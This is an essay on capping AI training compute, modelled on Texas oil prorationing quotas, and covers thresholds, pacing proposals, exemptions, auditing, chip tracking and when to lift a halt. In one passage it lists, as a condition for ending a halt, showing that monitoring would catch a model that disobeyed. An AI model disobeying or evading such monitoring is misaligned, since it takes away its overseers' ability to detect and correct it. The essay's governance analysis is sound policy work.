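Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The California, New York and Illinois laws set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. None of these laws limits how much compute a developer can use.

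Several proposals would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It has a lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> for post-training, the further training that developers give a model after the main run, so that nobody could keep improving models that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare this draft with three other proposals that set a ceiling:

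| Training compute in FLOP | What happens above this level |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Monitoring under the draft treaty |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban under the draft treaty |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | Extra duties in the EU; ban in one proposal; licensing in two others |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Safety duties in California, New York and Illinois |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Ban in the two proposals that require licences from 10<sup>25</sup> |

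The strictest ban sets its limit at a thousandth of the compute that the most lenient ones allow. The draft treaty put its ceiling slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. According to its notes, nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

Texas could judge the right total for oil production from buyers' stated plans and the level of unsold stocks, a much better guide than a regulator capping training compute would have. If the compute cap is too high, there may be no sign of it until a model causes harm, and if it is too low, people lose useful models, which is also hard to observe.

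### The Texas formula applied to AI

The formula for the market-demand factor still works once the government has chosen a total. Let D be the total training compute permitted in a year, E the compute used by exempt runs, and B the non-exempt training that developers plan. Then:

**F = (D − E) / B**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, E is 10<sup>27</sup> and B is 3 × 10<sup>28</sup>. The non-exempt runs share 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, so F is 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> / (3 × 10<sup>28</sup>), or 30 per cent. A developer that planned to use 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP may use 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

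Developers would have a reason to exaggerate their plans. If three developers each plan 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP but one claims 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>, B rises to 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> and F falls to 22.5 per cent. The developer that exaggerated gets 4.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 50 per cent more than before, and the honest ones get 2.25 × 10<sup>27</sup> each. Owners in Texas drilled unnecessary wells to earn a larger quota, but a well cost money. Inflating a plan costs almost nothing, so an agency would need to base each share on something it can check, such as the chips a developer has installed. That would encourage developers to buy more chips.

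The yearly total also does not limit the size of any one model. A well held to 30 per cent of its maximum produces less oil, but a developer can cancel its smaller projects and put its whole 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP into a single run. That is 30 times the level at which the American state laws begin to apply. If the danger comes from the most capable models, the law needs a ceiling on each run, whether or not it also has a yearly total.

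Under a mandated halt, F is zero for runs above the exemption ceiling. Suppose runs of up to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP are exempt. If the government sets D equal to E, no compute remains for larger runs, and F is 0 / B, or zero. Smaller runs continue, and total training can still grow unless the law limits their number.

### Why a fixed cap loosens over time

A barrel of oil did much the same work in 1960 as in 1932, but a given amount of compute produces a better model each year because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train.

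If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can do with 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP what used to take 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>. A fixed cap then permits twice as much effective training, and eight times as much after three such doublings, even if everyone complies and Congress doesn't change the law.

To keep effective training constant, the government would have to halve D with each doubling. In the example, D falls to 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. If exempt runs still use 10<sup>27</sup> and plans do not change, F drops from 30 per cent to about 13 per cent. The government would also have to halve the exemption limit, from 10<sup>26</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could now produce what the old limit allowed.

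Congress could put a schedule of reductions in the statute, but nobody knows how fast efficiency will improve. An agency could adjust the cap more accurately if the statute specifies what the agency must measure. The draft treaty gives its monitoring body a similar task.

### Limiting the research as well as the final run

A ceiling on each training run doesn't restrict the many smaller experiments that make training more efficient. Two proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would cover those experiments by limiting how a company uses all of its compute.

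AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out several options. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies may use their chips only for inference (running finished models) for outside customers. A looser version would require at least 70 per cent of compute to go to customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. The group admits that even the full pause has gaps: companies could generate training data beforehand, and human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

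Larsen and Dean's proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) is the closest to an oil quota. They would cap research on new capabilities at 15 per cent of a company's compute, down from 64 per cent in their example. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year, which they do not think would be enough.

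Their cap seems better aimed than a limit on single runs because it also slows the research that would make a fixed FLOP ceiling less effective. But it limits only the share of a company's chips used for research, so the company could do more research by acquiring more chips. If the example company acquired a little more than four times as many, 15 per cent of them would do as much research as 64 per cent did before. Texas avoided this problem by first setting the total number of barrels, and a compute law could first set the total number of chip-hours.

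### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Amodei wants a law that slows AI development, but he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that building it safely is possible. His outline for legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

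According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei suggested in September either capping the compute used for capabilities research or blocking models that reach a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second option because it rewards a company for making its models safer. A government agency could block a training run as well as a release, and Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train.

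The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law and that Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself as an experiment. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

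Amodei's capability thresholds are tied more directly to the danger than a FLOP count is, but they require much more judgment. A developer can calculate the FLOP in a planned run before it starts. It is harder to know whether the finished model will be able to help build a biological weapon, so an agency would have to stop the run based on a prediction or test the model partway through. The agency could combine the two methods, using a compute threshold to decide which runs need approval and capability tests to decide which may continue.

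Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause carelessly, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This rule would fit a compute cap well, because obeying the cap should protect a developer from a claim that it conspired to restrict output, but a model trained below the cap can still injure someone.

Other approaches leave more to the companies. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the September White House accord as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But when OpenAI's leaders called on November 30 for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, they named no government role or means of enforcement,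 as Parekh notes. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September.

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. But it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

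### Exemptions

The cap would exempt small training runs, as the oil quotas exempted marginal wells, but for a different reason. A small run is unlikely to be dangerous, and inspecting it would waste effort. The exemption would cover most universities and start-ups.

A cap on training compute should not copy the Texas exemption for newly discovered oil fields. That exemption encouraged exploration, but a new company that trains a very large model creates the same danger as an established one.

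Any exemption for small runs gives developers a reason to split large ones. A developer with a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could train a model to just below it, call the result finished, and start a "new" run from that model. The law should therefore count all the compute used to make a model, including post-training and the training of any earlier model it started from, as the American state laws already do in part. Affiliated companies should share one limit.

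Safety research is a harder case. Some of it requires training large models, so a halt that blocked it could delay the evidence needed to end the halt. But an experiment that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. AI Futures Project suggests that companies claiming compute for safety research publish the results and most of the code. A company would then gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety research, because its competitors could use whatever it found. The group would start by allowing a small share of compute for safety research, perhaps 5 per cent, and raise it if the arrangement works.

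### Proving compliance

A developer's computers can record every job they run, much as a meter records the oil from a well. Under the longer version of Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would log the chip-hours used by each job, converted into a common unit because chips differ in speed. Staff and AI tools would sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work. Each company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects. An outside auditor would check these reports.

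With additional safeguards, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. The tricks that worry them most include labelling capabilities research as something else and using another company's chips. The second is much like the hidden pipes in East Texas.

The Connally Act's certificates offer a partial remedy. Congress could require data centre operators to refuse any large training job that lacks a certificate, and protect them from damages claims, as it did for railroads and pipelines. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would require official approval before large runs, and seven would use on-site inspectors.

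Undeclared computers are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten measure data centres in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Satellites can reliably spot a site with 10,000 of them because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The satellite estimate rests on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

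This makes a low ceiling difficult to enforce. The draft treaty's notes say that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations. At that rate, a site with 1,000 of them, too small for satellites to identify, would reach the treaty's 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling in about 11 days but would take roughly three years to reach a looser ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup>. Enforcement gets harder as algorithms improve and the ceiling has to fall.

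Regulators have a better chance of controlling new chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the specialised memory they need, so officials could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Older chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for after a closer search.

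These problems are smaller at first for a purely American cap. The few frontier developers use very large data centres that officials can already locate. Congress could also cover training that American companies do abroad, which would remove the easiest way around the law. But without a foreign government's help, it could not stop a company in that country from training on its own chips there.

### Deciding when to lift a halt

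Texas loosened its limit on oil production when demand rose, but demand for better AI models doesn't show that training them has become safe, so a halt needs a different condition for ending. According to Felstead, Anthropic said in June that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds. In a statute, those thresholds could include passing specified tests, securing the model against theft and showing that monitoring would catch the model if it disobeyed. Writing the tests in advance would make it harder for officials to prolong a halt for political reasons, or to end one because companies are losing money. But the tests may miss what matters, so an agency would need some power to revise them, and would have to explain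 its changes publicly.

A numerical risk limit would be less precise than it looks. AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company to less than 1 per cent existential risk per month, as estimated by outside assessors. Twelve months at exactly 1 per cent would add up to a risk of about 11 per cent, which the group itself considers enormously high by the standards of aviation. Competent assessors could also disagree tenfold about the true figure, whereas forecasts of oil demand were never wrong by nearly that much.

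Ending the halt suddenly would be risky, because companies could spend the halt accumulating chips, data and research ideas, and then all start very large runs on the same day. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it from a worse position, and prefers to control the speed. The Texas formula would let an agency do this by raising F from zero to 10 per cent, testing the resulting models, and going higher only if they pass. The agency would also have to raise the ceiling on each run gradually, since the yearly percentage alone would not limit the size of the largest model.

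### Who gains from a halt

Texas quotas survived for decades largely because they raised the incomes of the producers they restricted. If an owner cut production from 100 barrels to 80 and the price rose from $1 to $1.40 a barrel, the owner would earn $112 instead of $100. A halt to AI training would mainly protect the public, who have no quota to defend and may never know whether the halt prevented a disaster.

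A halt would hurt some developers more than others. Suppose company A earns $10 billion a year from the leading model, and company B is three months from releasing a better one that would take half of A's sales. A one-year halt would let A keep about $3.75 billion that would otherwise have gone to B that year. A would also save the cost of training a successor. So the current leader might support a halt that the company in second place would fight, and the lead can change hands within months.

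Both could offset some of their losses by using the idle chips to serve customers. Chip sellers would have less to offset theirs. Parekh thinks a compute cap would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not.

An oil-field owner who obeyed the quota lost sales to a neighbour who broke it, and so had a reason to report the neighbour. A developer that had halted training would have just as much reason to report a rival that trained in secret. Rewards and legal protection for employees who report violations would also help, because many people work on a large training run and would know about it.

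### The capture objection

Critics such as Hanley and Rao distrust the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. A government cap is open to the same suspicion, because the companies know far more than any agency about how training works and could steer the agency toward a limit that suits them. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model is safe enough.

An equal ceiling for every company is probably the best protection against favouritism. AI Futures Project notes that a compute rule applies to all frontier companies alike, so a government cannot easily use it to punish one it dislikes. A risk assessment gives officials much more room to play favourites. This is a good reason to prefer compute limits to Amodei's capability thresholds, at least until independent testing improves. A company that passed the ceiling before the halt would keep its lead, but a smaller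 developer could catch up to the ceiling.

If the government permits some large runs under a yearly total, it could auction the rights each year. It should not give them away based on past training, because that would reward the biggest companies. In the earlier example, the government would auction rights to 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and the public would receive the money. Developers would gain nothing by exaggerating their plans, because they would have to pay for whatever they claimed. The government would need to limit each bidder's share, since the richest company might otherwise buy everything, and every winner would still have to meet the safety rules. One-year rights would also avoid creating permanent owners like the tobacco quota holders.

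An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the halt. A law that lapsed after 18 months, for example, could not go on protecting existing products from new competitors unless Congress renewed it. The oil precedents are only mildly encouraging, since Congress extended the temporary Connally Act twice and then made it permanent. The halt could also expire during a political deadlock while the models are still unsafe. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping the inspections and the requirement for advance approval in force after the halt ends.

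Staffing matters as much as the text of the law. Amodei's evaluators would work inside companies, as bank examiners do, and people who work alongside a company's engineers every day can come to share their views. The government, not the developer, should choose and pay the evaluators and rotate them among companies. It should also bar them from owning shares in AI companies and make them wait before taking a job at one. These rules would make recruitment harder, because most of the people who understand frontier training best work for the companies or hold their stock. The agency would therefore have to pay well above the usual government scale.
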